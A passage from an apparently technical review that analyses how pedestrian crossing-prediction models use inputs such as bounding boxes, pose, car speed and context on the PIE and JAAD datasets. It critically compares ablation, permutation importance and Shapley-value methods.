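In the same paper, people who slowed down and did not cross looked towards the car for longer than people who walked steadily across, which fits the behaviour of the waiting pedestrians in virtual reality. But people who sped up and crossed also looked for longer than the steady walkers. A long look seems to indicate that someone is assessing the car, and they may then cross or wait.

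### When viewers provide the labels

These experiments show which cues people can use, or which movements tend to come before a crossing, but not which cues a network uses. A network trained on dashcam data may rely on something easier. Schmidt and Färber's viewers made no more errors when they could not see the traffic. On PIE, by contrast, the stationary-car rule does well without any information about the pedestrian, so a network could score well there using hardly any of the cues that the psychologists studied.

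PIE and PSI use viewers' answers as the labels for crossing intention. A network trained on these labels is trained to reproduce human judgements, so any cue the viewers relied on is useful to it, even a misleading one.

For PIE, Rasouli and colleagues collected 27,630 answers from more than 700 people. The average answers of the laboratory and online groups correlated at 0.90, but single viewers were less reliable. The published consistency of 0.93 for the online workers applies to averages of ten people, and the standard formula converts it to about 0.57 for one person. In about 17% of the clips, 14 of the 15 viewers chose the same point on the five-point scale. The clips whose average answer was undecided showed people at the kerb or already on the road who were distracted by a phone or a companion. Bus stops near a crossing also caused confusion, because someone waiting for a bus looks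 much like someone waiting to cross.

The way Rasouli and colleagues presented the clips may have favoured static cues. The first and last frames of each clip were frozen for four seconds apiece so that viewers could get used to the scene. Viewers therefore saw eight seconds of still frames and three seconds of moving video. They may well have based their answers on where the pedestrian was standing and facing. If so, a network could do the task correctly by matching their labels without using motion.

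PSI records more of how judgements change over time, because its raters can revise them as the video plays. It also preserves some of the raters' disagreement, and the training method gives less weight to examples on which more raters disagreed with the majority. The raters also explain their estimates in writing, and some models learn to imitate these explanations, but people do not always report accurately which cues they used.

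Using viewers' judgments as labels can also reverse what a cue predicts. In *When Do They Cross?*, raters' estimates of crossing intention rose after a pedestrian slowed down, presumably because slowing near the road suggests that someone wants to get across. In the virtual-reality experiment, people who kept slowing down let the car go first. A network trained on intention labels could therefore learn to treat slowing as a sign that someone intends to cross, while one trained on crossing action could learn the opposite.

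## Retraining models with inputs removed or added

Researchers usually use ablation to find out which inputs a crossing predictor needs. They train a model with all its inputs, train it again with one removed or added, and compare the scores on the same test pedestrians. Most papers that propose a new model include a table of these results.

Ablation compares two separately trained networks, so it reveals little about how either one works. Suppose a network that receives the car's speed predicts a crossing whenever the car has stopped. If researchers remove the speed reading and retrain, the new network can learn to detect a stopped car from bounding boxes that no longer grow, and it may score just as well. That result would show that the remaining inputs are sufficient for the score, but the first network may still have depended completely on the speed reading.

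### Pictures, optical flow and boxes

In their 2021 benchmark, Kotseruba and colleagues retrained PCPA on PIE with three image inputs. Accuracy was 0.86 with only the area inside the bounding box, 0.87 with some of the surroundings and 0.88 with the whole scene. They concluded that the surroundings help, but AUC was 0.86, 0.86 and 0.85, so the model was no better at ranking pedestrians by how likely they were to cross. On JAAD, the choice of image made almost no difference.

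Replacing colour images with optical flow had a larger effect in I3D, a three-dimensional convolutional network. On PIE, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and recall from 0.58 to 0.90, although accuracy rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. AUC also rose on the full JAAD dataset, from 0.74 to 0.80, but fell from 0.56 to 0.51 on the version with behaviour labels only.

Optical flow may have helped I3D more by capturing the camera's movement than the pedestrian's. Flow records change between frames, and Kotseruba and colleagues computed it for the entire scene, where the background hardly shifts when the car is standing still. It could therefore indicate whether the car was stationary, and the stationary-car rule alone has an AUC of 0.78 on similar PIE samples.

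Achaji, Moreau and colleagues (2021), in *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?*, trained transformers on bounding boxes without pictures, pose or speed. The models received four numbers per frame for sixteen frames. The simplest version had an accuracy of 0.88 on PIE. A version that also learned to forecast the pedestrian's future boxes reached 0.91, compared with 0.87 for PCPA with all its inputs.

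So half a second of boxes was enough to outscore the best model in the benchmark. But when Achaji and colleagues retrained PCPA on boxes alone, it did worse than guessing. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) also tried boxes alone, as part of a larger ablation. All three models used PIE, sixteen frames and a time to event of one to two seconds.

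| Model given only boxes | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PCPA, retrained by Achaji and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Transformer of Li and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Best transformer of Achaji and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The boxes contain the same information in each case. A reader who saw only the PCPA result would conclude that they are nearly worthless, and one who saw only the last result would conclude that little else matters. Achaji and colleagues attribute the gap to transformers being better than recurrent networks, but Li and colleagues' model is also a transformer. An ablation score depends on both what an input contains and how well a particular network learned to use it.

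The transformer's success with boxes does not show that it is a motion predictor either. One box already gives position and approximate distance, and a sequence of boxes can reveal whether the car has stopped. Achaji and colleagues did not train a version on the last box alone, which would have shown how much the earlier fifteen add.

They worried that their model had found a bias in PIE, so they also trained the simplest transformer on a simulated dataset of nearly 55,000 pedestrians, where it reached 0.90. This shows that a model can also predict what simulated pedestrians do from boxes, but a simulator has regularities of its own, so the result can't rule out a bias in PIE. As a second check, they pretrained on the simulated data before training on PIE, and report that F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.88 while accuracy rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. These figures are hard to reconcile. If both F1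 scores were calculated in the same way, the figures without pretraining are possible only if at most 34% of the test samples are crossings, and the figures with it only if at least 37% are.

In the other check, 26 volunteers watched half-second clips of a black rectangle moving across a white background and predicted whether the pedestrian it represented would cross 1.5 seconds later. They were right 70% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, and the best volunteer scored 88%. Most mentioned the rectangle's speed, direction and change of size. But the volunteers had practised on 26 similar clips that showed the correct answers, so they could have learned the same peculiarities of the dataset as the transformer. The survey does confirm that people can get useful information from a moving box, though less than Schmidt and Färber's viewers got from the full video.

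### The car's speed

In more recent ablations on PIE, removing the ego-vehicle's speed also reduced performance the most. Landry and Akhloufi tested this on TrajFusionNet, their 2025 model, and on its 2026 successor, TrajFusionNet+. Both models receive the pedestrian's bounding boxes, the ego-vehicle's speed and scene images. They also forecast the boxes and speed for the next two seconds, and use this forecast to predict crossing.

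| Version | TrajFusionNet: accuracy | AUC | TrajFusionNet+: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Without speed | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Without the forecast in the sequence branch | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Retraining TrajFusionNet+ without the car's speed lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.76, so it missed twice as many crossings. The full JAAD dataset has only rough categories for the car's motion, and removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.01.

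Removing the forecast (the last row of the table) lowers accuracy almost as much as removing the speed, even though the network calculates the forecast from boxes and speeds it already receives. This is likely because Landry and Akhloufi trained the forecasting part on 49,527 sequences, about ten times as many as they had for crossing itself, and the forecast reflects what that part learned about how boxes move. Removing an input can therefore lower accuracy because the network loses useful processing, even when it still receives the same information about the pedestrian.

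Li and colleagues tried more combinations of inputs. Their model receives only numbers and labels that human annotators attached to each frame, not images. The behaviour labels record whether the person is walking, looking at the car or gesturing, and which direction they are moving. The environment labels cover traffic lights, crosswalks, signs and road layout. The scores below are for PIE.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
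|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Boxes and environment | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Boxes and behaviour | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Boxes and speed | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Everything except speed | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Everything except behaviour | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Everything except environment | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Everything | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A model given only boxes and speed ranks pedestrians about as well as one given all the inputs. Adding the labels raises accuracy from 0.83 to 0.90, but some of that gain may come from where the cut-off for predicting a crossing falls. With boxes and speed, the model identifies 87% of crossings, and 65% of its crossing predictions are correct. With all the inputs, it identifies 81%, and 83% of its crossing predictions are correct. A stricter cut-off would also make the smaller model identify fewer crossings and raise the share of its crossing predictions that are correct.

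These experiments don't show why the car's speed is so useful. Speed helps a model interpret the pedestrian's movement in the picture, and it also hints at the human driver's judgement. Removing the speed reading removes both uses at once, so ablation can't distinguish between them.

Even a behaviour label for a single frame may contain information about movement, because annotators who can play the video know that a person is walking. Adding these labels to the boxes raised accuracy on the full JAAD dataset from 0.72 to 0.90. But JAAD's bystanders, none of whom cross, have no behaviour labels. Depending on how Li and colleagues filled in the missing labels, the input may have revealed which people were bystanders.

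*MTF-Net* matches the accuracy of models that use the car's speed, although it receives no speed and uses the pedestrian's box from the last frame only. It reports an accuracy on PIE of 0.89 with boxes and pose, 0.91 with local context added and 0.93 with maps of depth and of the objects in the scene. Speed made a difference of 0.03 to 0.07 to the other models' accuracy. *MTF-Net* probably recovers some of the same information from the pictures, since its maps cover every frame of the window and can show whether the car is approaching the things around it.

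### Current scores and run-to-run variation

The scores on PIE have risen since the benchmark, though by less than the number of new models might suggest.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA (2021) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| *MTF-Net* (2026) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The figures for *MTF-Net* are not directly comparable with the rest, because it splits the data differently and uses half the frame rate. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a model called Faster-PCPNet has the highest accuracy, 0.94. Their own model is the most accurate on the full JAAD dataset, at 0.93. On the version of JAAD with behaviour labels only, which leaves out the easy bystanders, their model and TrajFusionNet both reach just 0.74.

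Many of the differences in ablation tables are only 0.01 or 0.02, and a network's score varies somewhat between training runs because training starts from random values. Li and colleagues, unusually, measured this variation. They trained their complete model five times and found a standard deviation on PIE of 0.005 for accuracy and 0.031 for AUC. With that much variation, two runs of the same model would differ by up to about 0.014 in accuracy and 0.09 in AUC 95% of the time.

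If other models vary as much between runs, the loss of accuracy from removing speed is too large to be due to chance. The difference of 0.02 between PCPA with only the area inside the box and PCPA with the whole scene is also slightly more than chance would usually produce. Chance could easily produce differences of 0.01, such as those between one PCPA image input and the next, or the drop from 0.93 to 0.92 when Landry and Akhloufi removed a branch of TrajFusionNet+ that represents nearby people, vehicles and road as a graph. Removing the behaviour or environment labels from the model of Li and colleagues lowers accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03, which is more than the variation between runs. It also raises AUC from 0.89 to 0.92 or 0.93, but that is well within the variation between runs.

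Other models may vary more. Achaji and colleagues warn that their results changed markedly between runs with identical settings, but they do not say by how much, so the advantage of 0.03 for their forecasting version is uncertain. Published AUCs for PCPA on PIE also range from 0.83 to 0.91, although its published accuracy is always 0.86 or 0.87.

*MTF-Net* averages its results over three runs but doesn't report how much they varied. Each added image input raised the model's accuracy by 0.02, but lengthening the window from 15 frames to 20 lowered it by the same amount, from 0.93 to 0.91. A longer window that ends at the same moment contains everything in the shorter one, so this loss must come from the network or its training. The paper attributes it to noise added by the extra frames. Under either explanation, the result is not evidence that pedestrians' earlier movements are uninformative.

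Repeated training also doesn't capture the variation that comes from which pedestrians happen to be in the test set. PIE's test set has 719 pedestrians. If each counted once, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.01 from the choice of pedestrians alone. Comparing two models on the same pedestrians reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

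### Traffic lights and crosswalks

The ablations so far concern crossing action, whereas Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, tested what helps predict crossing intention. Their recurrent network receives image patches and boxes, and also classifies what the pedestrian is doing and will do next, using seven categories such as waiting and going towards the crossing point. They then added information about one type of object at a time. The last column below gives the average score of people labelled as intending to cross minus the average score of everyone else.

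| Added to the network | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Crosswalks | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Traffic lights | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Bus and train stops | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Traffic signs | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| The ego-vehicle's motion | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Other road users | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All six | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that traffic lights and crosswalks matter most, which fits intuition, but the AUC figures are weak support for this. A network can learn to ignore a useless input, so an ideal network would never get worse when given more inputs. But adding other road users lowered the AUC by 0.08, more than adding crosswalks raised it. Random variation and imperfect training evidently have effects as large as the ones the experiment is meant to detect.

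The differences in average score are clearer evidence for lights and crosswalks, since no other input increased those differences. But this measure also grows when a network becomes more confident without ranking pedestrians any better. Accuracy doesn't help here, because the complete model scores 0.82, the same as a rule that always predicts an intention to cross.

The added objects improved the prediction in one case and worsened it in another. For a person waiting for a bus, the score for not wanting to cross rose from 0.35 to 0.89 once the network received information about the surroundings, including the bus stop. For a person waiting to cross a street without a crosswalk, light or sign, the crossing score fell from 0.80 to 0.31. Yao and colleagues attribute this error to the missing infrastructure and to the weight the network gave two passing cars. With the new inputs, the network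 relied less on the pedestrian's own behaviour, which had led to a better prediction in this case.

Adding information about the car's motion lowered AUC for predicting intention, but it is the most valuable addition for predicting action on PIE. This makes sense if much of its value comes from showing whether the person will get the chance to cross. Someone can want to cross whether or not the approaching car is slowing down.

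### Comparing models of action and intention

Rasouli and Kotseruba compared the two tasks directly by training four existing models on each. SFGRU and PCPA use pictures of the pedestrian and estimated pose. BiPed and PedFormer rely mainly on the pedestrian's trajectory and the car's own motion, with simplified maps of the scene. For intention, the models chose between "wants to cross", "does not want to" and "unsure", and the correct answer was the averaged judgement of PIE's viewers. The results for PIE are below.

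| | SFGRU | PCPA | BiPed | PedFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: accuracy | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Action: AUC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Intention: accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Intention: precision | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Intention: AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The trajectory models did better on action. On intention, the image models had higher accuracy and SFGRU had much higher precision, but PedFormer had a higher AUC. Rasouli and Kotseruba suggest that judging intention probably requires details such as head orientation and posture. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because 75% of the test samples are labelled "wants to cross", so a model that always gave that answer would be about as accurate as SFGRU.

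PedFormer's lead was largest in event risk assessment, which means predicting which part of the picture the pedestrian will be in three seconds later. Its average precision, a measure of ranking, was 0.45 on PIE, while no other model exceeded 0.26. In action prediction, its AUC was 0.07 higher than SFGRU's on PIE but only 0.02 higher on JAAD, which lacks measured speed.

The four models differ in both their inputs and their training tasks, so these results can't show whether trajectories are more useful than pictures. All four receive boxes and information about the car's motion. SFGRU and PCPA also receive pictures and pose, but only BiPed and PedFormer learn to forecast trajectories at the same time as crossing. Results from TrajFusionNet suggest that forecasting alone could account for a gain of about 0.03. Separating the effects would require training the same network with and without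 pictures, and with and without the forecasting task.

Rasouli and Kotseruba also broke down the action results by the car's speed. PedFormer's average precision was 0.95 when the car was stationary, 0.73 at 10 to 20 km/h and 0.16 above 30 km/h. The researchers attribute the decline to the effect of camera movement on the picture and to pedestrians' uncertainty about whether they can go. But part of the decline occurs because average precision depends on how common crossings are, and they are rarer when the car is moving faster. A random ranking would score about 0.79, 0.10 and 0.04 at the same speeds. Above 30 km/h, PedFormer therefore still does much better than chance, but most of the people it ranks highest do not cross.

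The comparison also measured how consistent a model's predictions are for the same pedestrian, which ordinary scores leave out. Each pedestrian has several overlapping half-second samples, which start about a third of a second apart. Rasouli and Kotseruba's hard metric credits the model for a pedestrian only if its predictions for all of that person's samples are right. Their soft metric averages the samples instead.

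| Accuracy per pedestrian on PIE | SFGRU | PCPA | BiPed | PedFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, soft | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Action, hard | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Intention, soft | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Intention, hard | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Over two seconds, even PedFormer makes at least one wrong prediction about action for a fifth of the pedestrians. A car that acted on each prediction might brake, release the brake and then brake again for the same person. Rasouli and Kotseruba propose training models to change their predictions less abruptly. They also propose reducing the effect of accidental correlations with the surroundings.

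A good motion predictor should revise its estimate when someone slows down at the kerb, so fluctuation is not always a fault. A steady model may also be consistently wrong. SFGRU's confidence in its action predictions changed the least between samples, yet it had the lowest hard scores. The measures would be more informative about motion if they separated revisions that follow a change in the pedestrian's movement from those that follow no visible change.

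Finally, Rasouli and Kotseruba trained PedFormer to predict intention and action together. It got both right for 63% of the samples, only action for 23%, only intention for 11% and neither for 3.5%. So a model can correctly predict what a person will do but be wrong about what they want. This could happen if it predicts the action largely from the traffic situation.

### Adding information to a prompt

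Researchers can add an input to a vision-language model without retraining it by writing the input into the prompt. Azarmi and colleagues did this on JAAD and PIE, adding the car's speed and instructions to consider the pedestrian's posture and other physical cues. They report that including the speed, its changes over time and wording that draws attention to timing raised accuracy by up to 19.8%. Automatically optimised prompts raised it by a further 12.5%.

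Adding text to a prompt leaves the network unchanged, so a change in its answers shows that the text affected them, which ablation by retraining cannot establish. But a prompt can supply reasoning as well as data. An instruction to look at posture suggests what to use without adding information about the pedestrian, and a sentence stating that the car is slowing down gives the model a conclusion it would otherwise have to draw from the frames. If its answers improve after such a sentence, that is evidence that it can use a written description of motion, but not that it can detect motion in the video.

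## Disturbing the inputs of trained models

Researchers can also test a crossing predictor without retraining it, by giving it wrong inputs. Suppose a model gives a woman at the kerb a 90% chance of crossing. If researchers replace her bounding boxes with another pedestrian's and keep her pose, her image patches and the car's speed the same, any change in that figure comes from the boxes. Unlike ablation, this test examines what a single network depends on.

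### Swapping an input between pedestrians

The usual measure is permutation importance, the loss in score when one input of a trained model is swapped between examples. *Research on Pedestrian Crossing Decision Models and Predictions Based on Machine Learning* describes the procedure. Researchers score the model on the original data, shuffle one input at random across the examples while keeping everything else in place, and score the model again. They repeat the shuffle and average the losses:

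PI = (1/N) × [(M − M₁) + (M − M₂) + … + (M − M_N)]

M is the score with the correct inputs, and M₁ to M_N are the scores after each of N shuffles.

The stationary-car rule is a simple example because its only input is the car's speed. It is right for 85% of the PIE samples described earlier. The car stands still in 22% of the samples, and 28% of all the samples end in a crossing. After speed is shuffled across samples, the rule matches the outcome only by chance, in 0.22 × 0.28 + 0.78 × 0.72 = 62% of cases. The importance of speed is therefore 85 − 62 = 23 percentage points. Every other input has zero importance because the rule doesn't use it.

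The measure is harder to interpret when two inputs contain the same information. Suppose 50 of 100 pedestrians cross. Those 50 are the only ones facing the road, and both the pose and the image patch show this. The box shows whether a person is at the kerb, which correctly predicts whether they cross for 80 of the 100. The model makes the prediction that at least two of the three inputs support, so it is right about all 100.

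If researchers shuffle the poses, half of the people receive a misleading one. The patch is still correct, so the answer changes only where the box is also misleading, which happens for 10 people on average. The pose therefore has an importance of 10 points, and so does the patch. But if researchers replace both with those of the same other person, the model is right only half the time, a loss of 50 points. Shuffled separately, the pose and the patch each look minor, although the direction the person faces determines every answer.

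### Shuffling within similar traffic situations

In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) applied this test to five crossing predictors. SingleRNN and SFRNN (also called SFGRU) are recurrent networks, PCPA adds three-dimensional convolution, CAPformer is a transformer and VMIGI is a graph network. All five receive bounding boxes, pose, local context and the ego-vehicle's speed over 15 frames. The window ends when the pedestrian and the driver are attending to each other, and the models predict whether the person will cross half a second later. The 892 samples come from PIE's test and validation clips, and 258 of them are crossings.

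An ordinary shuffle would combine inputs that cannot occur together. For example, a pedestrian whose boxes are growing quickly because the car is approaching might be given a car speed of zero from a sample recorded at a red light. The model's output for such a combination is weak evidence of how it handles real traffic. Azarmi and colleagues argue that ignoring the context can bias the scores and make them more variable. They therefore grouped the samples into 16 context sets by type of road, traffic light, presence of a zebra crossing, the pedestrian's distance and the car's motion, and shuffled inputs only within each set.

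Shuffling within a set makes the inputs more realistic, but it also hides the effect of anything that all samples in the set have in common. In the stopped-car set, every speed is zero, so shuffling speeds changes nothing. Speed would therefore score zero there even for the stationary-car rule, which uses no other input. Most sets also control for only one condition, so the set of four-way intersections still includes both stopped and moving cars.

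Some sets are also small. Only 37 samples have a yellow light, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 2.7 points. Azarmi and colleagues repeated the shuffle as many times as a set has samples. This averages out the randomness in who is swapped with whom, but the result still depends on which pedestrians happen to be in the set.

The mean losses across models and contexts were as follows.

| Shuffled input | Loss of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation |
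|---|---|---|
| Bounding boxes | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| Ego-vehicle speed | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Local context | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Pose | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Disturbing the boxes lowered AUC the most for every model. The exact figures are less certain than this ranking, because the reported mean loss for boxes is 9.2 points, but the losses listed for the five models range from 6.6 to 8.5 and average 7.6.

Attention weights, which a network assigns to its inputs when combining them, can give a different impression. In a clear crossing case, the model in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* gives each of its four input streams a weight of about 0.25. These weights describe how the network mixes its inputs, not how much its answer would change if one of them were wrong.

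The models lose 5.1 points when speed is disturbed, much less than the 23 points for the stationary-car rule. They may depend less on speed than the rule does, but they can also infer from the boxes whether the car is moving, and speed hardly varies in some of the context sets.

Azarmi and colleagues also swapped speeds between contexts. For pedestrians who crossed in front of a slowing car, they substituted speeds from cars travelling at a constant speed, which lowered AUC by 12.8 points. For pedestrians who did not cross in front of a car at constant speed, they substituted speeds from slowing cars, which lowered AUC by 7.8 points. We would expect both losses if the models treat braking as a sign that someone will cross. Azarmi and colleagues conclude that speed can bias models towards the driver's behaviour, which fits the respectable score of a model they trained on speed alone. But a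 wrong speed also makes the drift and growth of the boxes misleading, which may account for some of the loss.

They then retrained three of the models, replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. None improved, and the best, PCPA, reached an accuracy of 0.84. The same two swaps now lowered AUC by 6.9 and 4.8 points. These smaller drops suggest that the models depend less on the driver, but the new input still contains most of the information about speed. If a pedestrian stands still almost straight ahead, the distance shrinks at nearly the car's speed.

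### What a swapped box sequence destroys

When researchers swap one pedestrian's box sequence for another's, they replace the person's position in the picture, their apparent size and all the changes between frames at once. The high score for boxes therefore does not show that these models are motion predictors.

The swap would reduce the accuracy of a model that uses only the last of the fifteen boxes, because that box would now belong to someone else. It would also reduce the accuracy of a model that calculates walking speed by comparing all fifteen, so either model could lose nine points.

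All the boxes in the stopped-car set come from stationary cars, so shuffling them cannot mislead a model about whether the car is moving. Shuffling still lowered PCPA's score by 9.2 points and VMIGI's by 9.3. These two models therefore use the boxes for more than the car's motion. They depend on where the pedestrian is, how large the box is, how the pedestrian moves, or some combination of these.

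A finer swap could separate position from movement. Fifteen boxes are equivalent to the last box plus the fourteen changes leading up to it. Researchers could pair each person's last box with someone else's changes. A model that uses only the last box would give the same answers, while a motion predictor would become less accurate. Researchers could also keep the changes and swap the last box.

The two people would need to be at a similar distance from cars moving at a similar speed. Otherwise, the same 20-pixel drift might come from walking in one case and from the car's approach in the other. Samples from stopped cars would be the easiest to use, and this dataset has 193 of them.

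Swapping poses or image patches has the same limitation. A sequence of poses contains both posture and gait, so even with a high score for pose, we would not know which of the two a model used.

### The dispute over pose

Azarmi and colleagues point out that their low score for pose contradicts several studies that found it very important. One of these, *Is the Pedestrian going to Cross?* (2018), classified pedestrians using features of an 18-joint skeleton. *A Real-Time Predictive Pedestrian Collision Warning Service for Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2020) also describes three-dimensional pose as crucial and reports 91% accuracy. But that system also used information about the vehicle and the environment, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much pose contributed.

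More recently, Li and Wang (2026), in *STC-MGNet*, trained a graph network on 32-frame clips, each about one second long. They then retrained it with different inputs and obtained these results on PIE.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Pose and image patch | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Pose and speed | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

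The network ranks pedestrians as well with pose alone as with all its inputs. The additional inputs raise accuracy and recall but not AUC, so much of the gain may again come from the cut-off.

These results and the loss of only 1.3 points can both be correct, because the two methods measure different things. Li and Wang measured how well a network can predict crossing from pose alone. Azarmi and colleagues measured how much worse a network predicts when its pose input is wrong but its other inputs are right. In the example with 100 pedestrians, a model given only the pose would be right about all of them, yet shuffling the pose lowered the three-input model's accuracy by only 10 points.

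Redundancy with the image patch is therefore a plausible explanation. The patch shows the same body as the skeleton, and adding the patch to pose barely changed Li and Wang's results on PIE. Swapping both inputs at once would test this. If that lowered the score by much more than the two separate losses combined, about 6 points, the models would depend on the pedestrian's body more than either separate loss suggests.

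Pose may overlap even more with the boxes. A skeleton is a set of joint positions in the image, and a rectangle drawn around those joints nearly matches the bounding box. Unless researchers remove the body's position and size, "pose alone" also includes where the person is and roughly how far away. Li and Wang's network receives no boxes, so the skeleton may have partly served as a bounding box.

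The JAAD results fit this explanation. On the full dataset, where position helps to pick out the bystanders, a model given only pose has an AUC of 0.81. On the version without bystanders, where position helps less, AUC drops to 0.59 and accuracy to 0.62. The published precision and recall imply that about 63% of those samples are crossings, so always predicting a crossing would be about as accurate. Retraining on skeletons centred on the hips and scaled to the same height would show how much of the result comes from posture and gait.

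Azarmi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the pose estimates are unreliable when pedestrians are distant or partly hidden. The comparison is uneven, since the boxes come from the dataset's annotations and the poses from a program. A third of the 892 samples show people more than 30 metres away, and only 59 show anyone within 15 metres. With the camera from the earlier example, a person 1.7 metres tall is 57 pixels high at 30 metres, so a three-pixel error moves a joint by 9 centimetres, which could easily hide the start of a step.

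In the stopped-car set, the importance of pose rose to 1.8 points for PCPA and 3.4 for VMIGI. Azarmi and colleagues suggest this is because poses are easier to detect when the vehicle is stationary. But the vehicle's speed can't help tell these pedestrians apart, so the models may also have relied more on their other inputs. Repeating the test with better pose estimates would help distinguish the two explanations. In *Context-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction with Evidence Accumulation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Azarmi (2025) used synthetic images to make pose estimation more robust, which could make that test possible.

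If noise is the cause, the low score still describes these models accurately, because a network trained on bad skeletons learns to give them little weight. But it doesn't mean that posture is uninformative, as Quintero and colleagues' results with accurate motion-capture postures show.

Swapping the whole skeleton may also fail to show which joints a crossing predictor depends on. *Legs Over Arms* (2026), which concerns trajectories seen from a robot, cites earlier work in which focusing on the leg and shoulder joints improved predictions of a pedestrian's direction. Researchers could swap the legs and arms separately.

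### Looking for causes in individual errors

Another way to study the inputs is to examine a model's mistakes one at a time. *Interpretable AI for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, a project at the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics, built an interactive dashboard for this that shows the frames, boxes, skeletons and speeds behind each prediction on PIE clips the model did not see in training. The model was right 91.4% of the time, and half of its 60 errors were missed crossings.

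In several of the missed crossings, someone was standing in front of the target pedestrian and the pose program had drawn the skeleton on that person instead. This fault is more specific than general noise, because the skeleton may be accurate but show the wrong person. Experts who worked with the project suggested leaving out the pose while the target is fully hidden. To confirm that the misplaced skeletons caused the errors, the researchers would have to correct the skeletons and see whether the predictions changed.

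The dashboard also groups inputs by influence. Boxes, local context and speed are in the top group, pose is "conditionally influential", and optical flow, depth and maps of the objects in the scene are in the bottom group. This agrees with the permutation scores but does not independently confirm them, because the ranking comes from consulting experts, and Azarmi and Rezaei belong to the project team. Mohan, Rezaei and colleagues present the dashboard in *An Interactive Visual System to Interpret Pedestrian Crossing Intention Predictions* as a way to make the model's reasoning transparent, but the charts only show how the inputs correlate with whether the model was right.

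People who crossed were walking in more of the frames than people who did not, whether the model predicted their crossing or missed it. LIDA calls walking a strong signal of crossing, but this finding shows only that walking is associated with crossing in PIE, not that the model used it.

The researchers also conclude that the model misses crossings more often at higher speeds. They base this on the car's average speed, which was higher in missed crossings than in false alarms for most types of vehicle motion. To show this, they would need the share of crossings the model misses at each speed.

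### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Permutation importance gives redundant inputs too little credit because it disturbs them one at a time. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. The value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs and S is any group of them that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are correct. The last bracket is the improvement in score from adding input *i* to S, and the fraction in front weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

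In the example with 100 pedestrians, suppose the missing inputs all come from one randomly chosen person. The model is then right 50% of the time with no correct inputs, 60% with only the pose, 90% with the pose and box, and 100% with the pose and patch. There are six possible orders in which to restore the three inputs:

- The pose comes first in two orders and raises accuracy by 10 points, from 50% to 60%.
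- It comes second in two orders and raises accuracy by 40 points, either from 60% to 100% after the patch or from 50% to 90% after the box.
- It comes last in two orders and raises accuracy by 10 points, from 90% to 100%.

The average is 20 points. The same calculation for all three inputs gives the following.

| Input | Permutation importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 10 | 20 |
| Image patch | 10 | 20 |
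| Box | 0 | 10 |

The Shapley values add up to 50 points, the difference between having no correct inputs and having all of them. But the method can only divide credit among the inputs researchers define. If they treat the whole box sequence as one input, its Shapley value combines the effects of position and movement, just as its permutation importance does.

The number of combinations doubles with every added input, so researchers often estimate the values from a sample of them. Azarmi and colleagues decided against the method for their crossing predictors because it does not naturally handle sequences and is hard to apply to models that combine different types of input.

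### Walking alone and playing basketball

Developers of models that forecast trajectories rather than crossings often credit the models' success partly to accounting for how road users react to one another. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to measure how much the target's own past and the presence of neighbours each reduced these models' forecasting error.

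To remove a neighbour, they cut its link to the target in the model, as if the neighbour had never been there. To remove the target's own past, they replaced it with the track of someone standing still. They also added neighbours from other scenes or times, who could not have influenced the target.

On three common datasets, covering pedestrians in public places, a university campus and city driving, the target's own past accounted for nearly all of the reduction in error. Even the most influential neighbour contributed almost nothing, and a real neighbour contributed no more than a random one. Removing all the neighbours left the average error of Trajectron++, one of the models, at 0.49 on the driving data.

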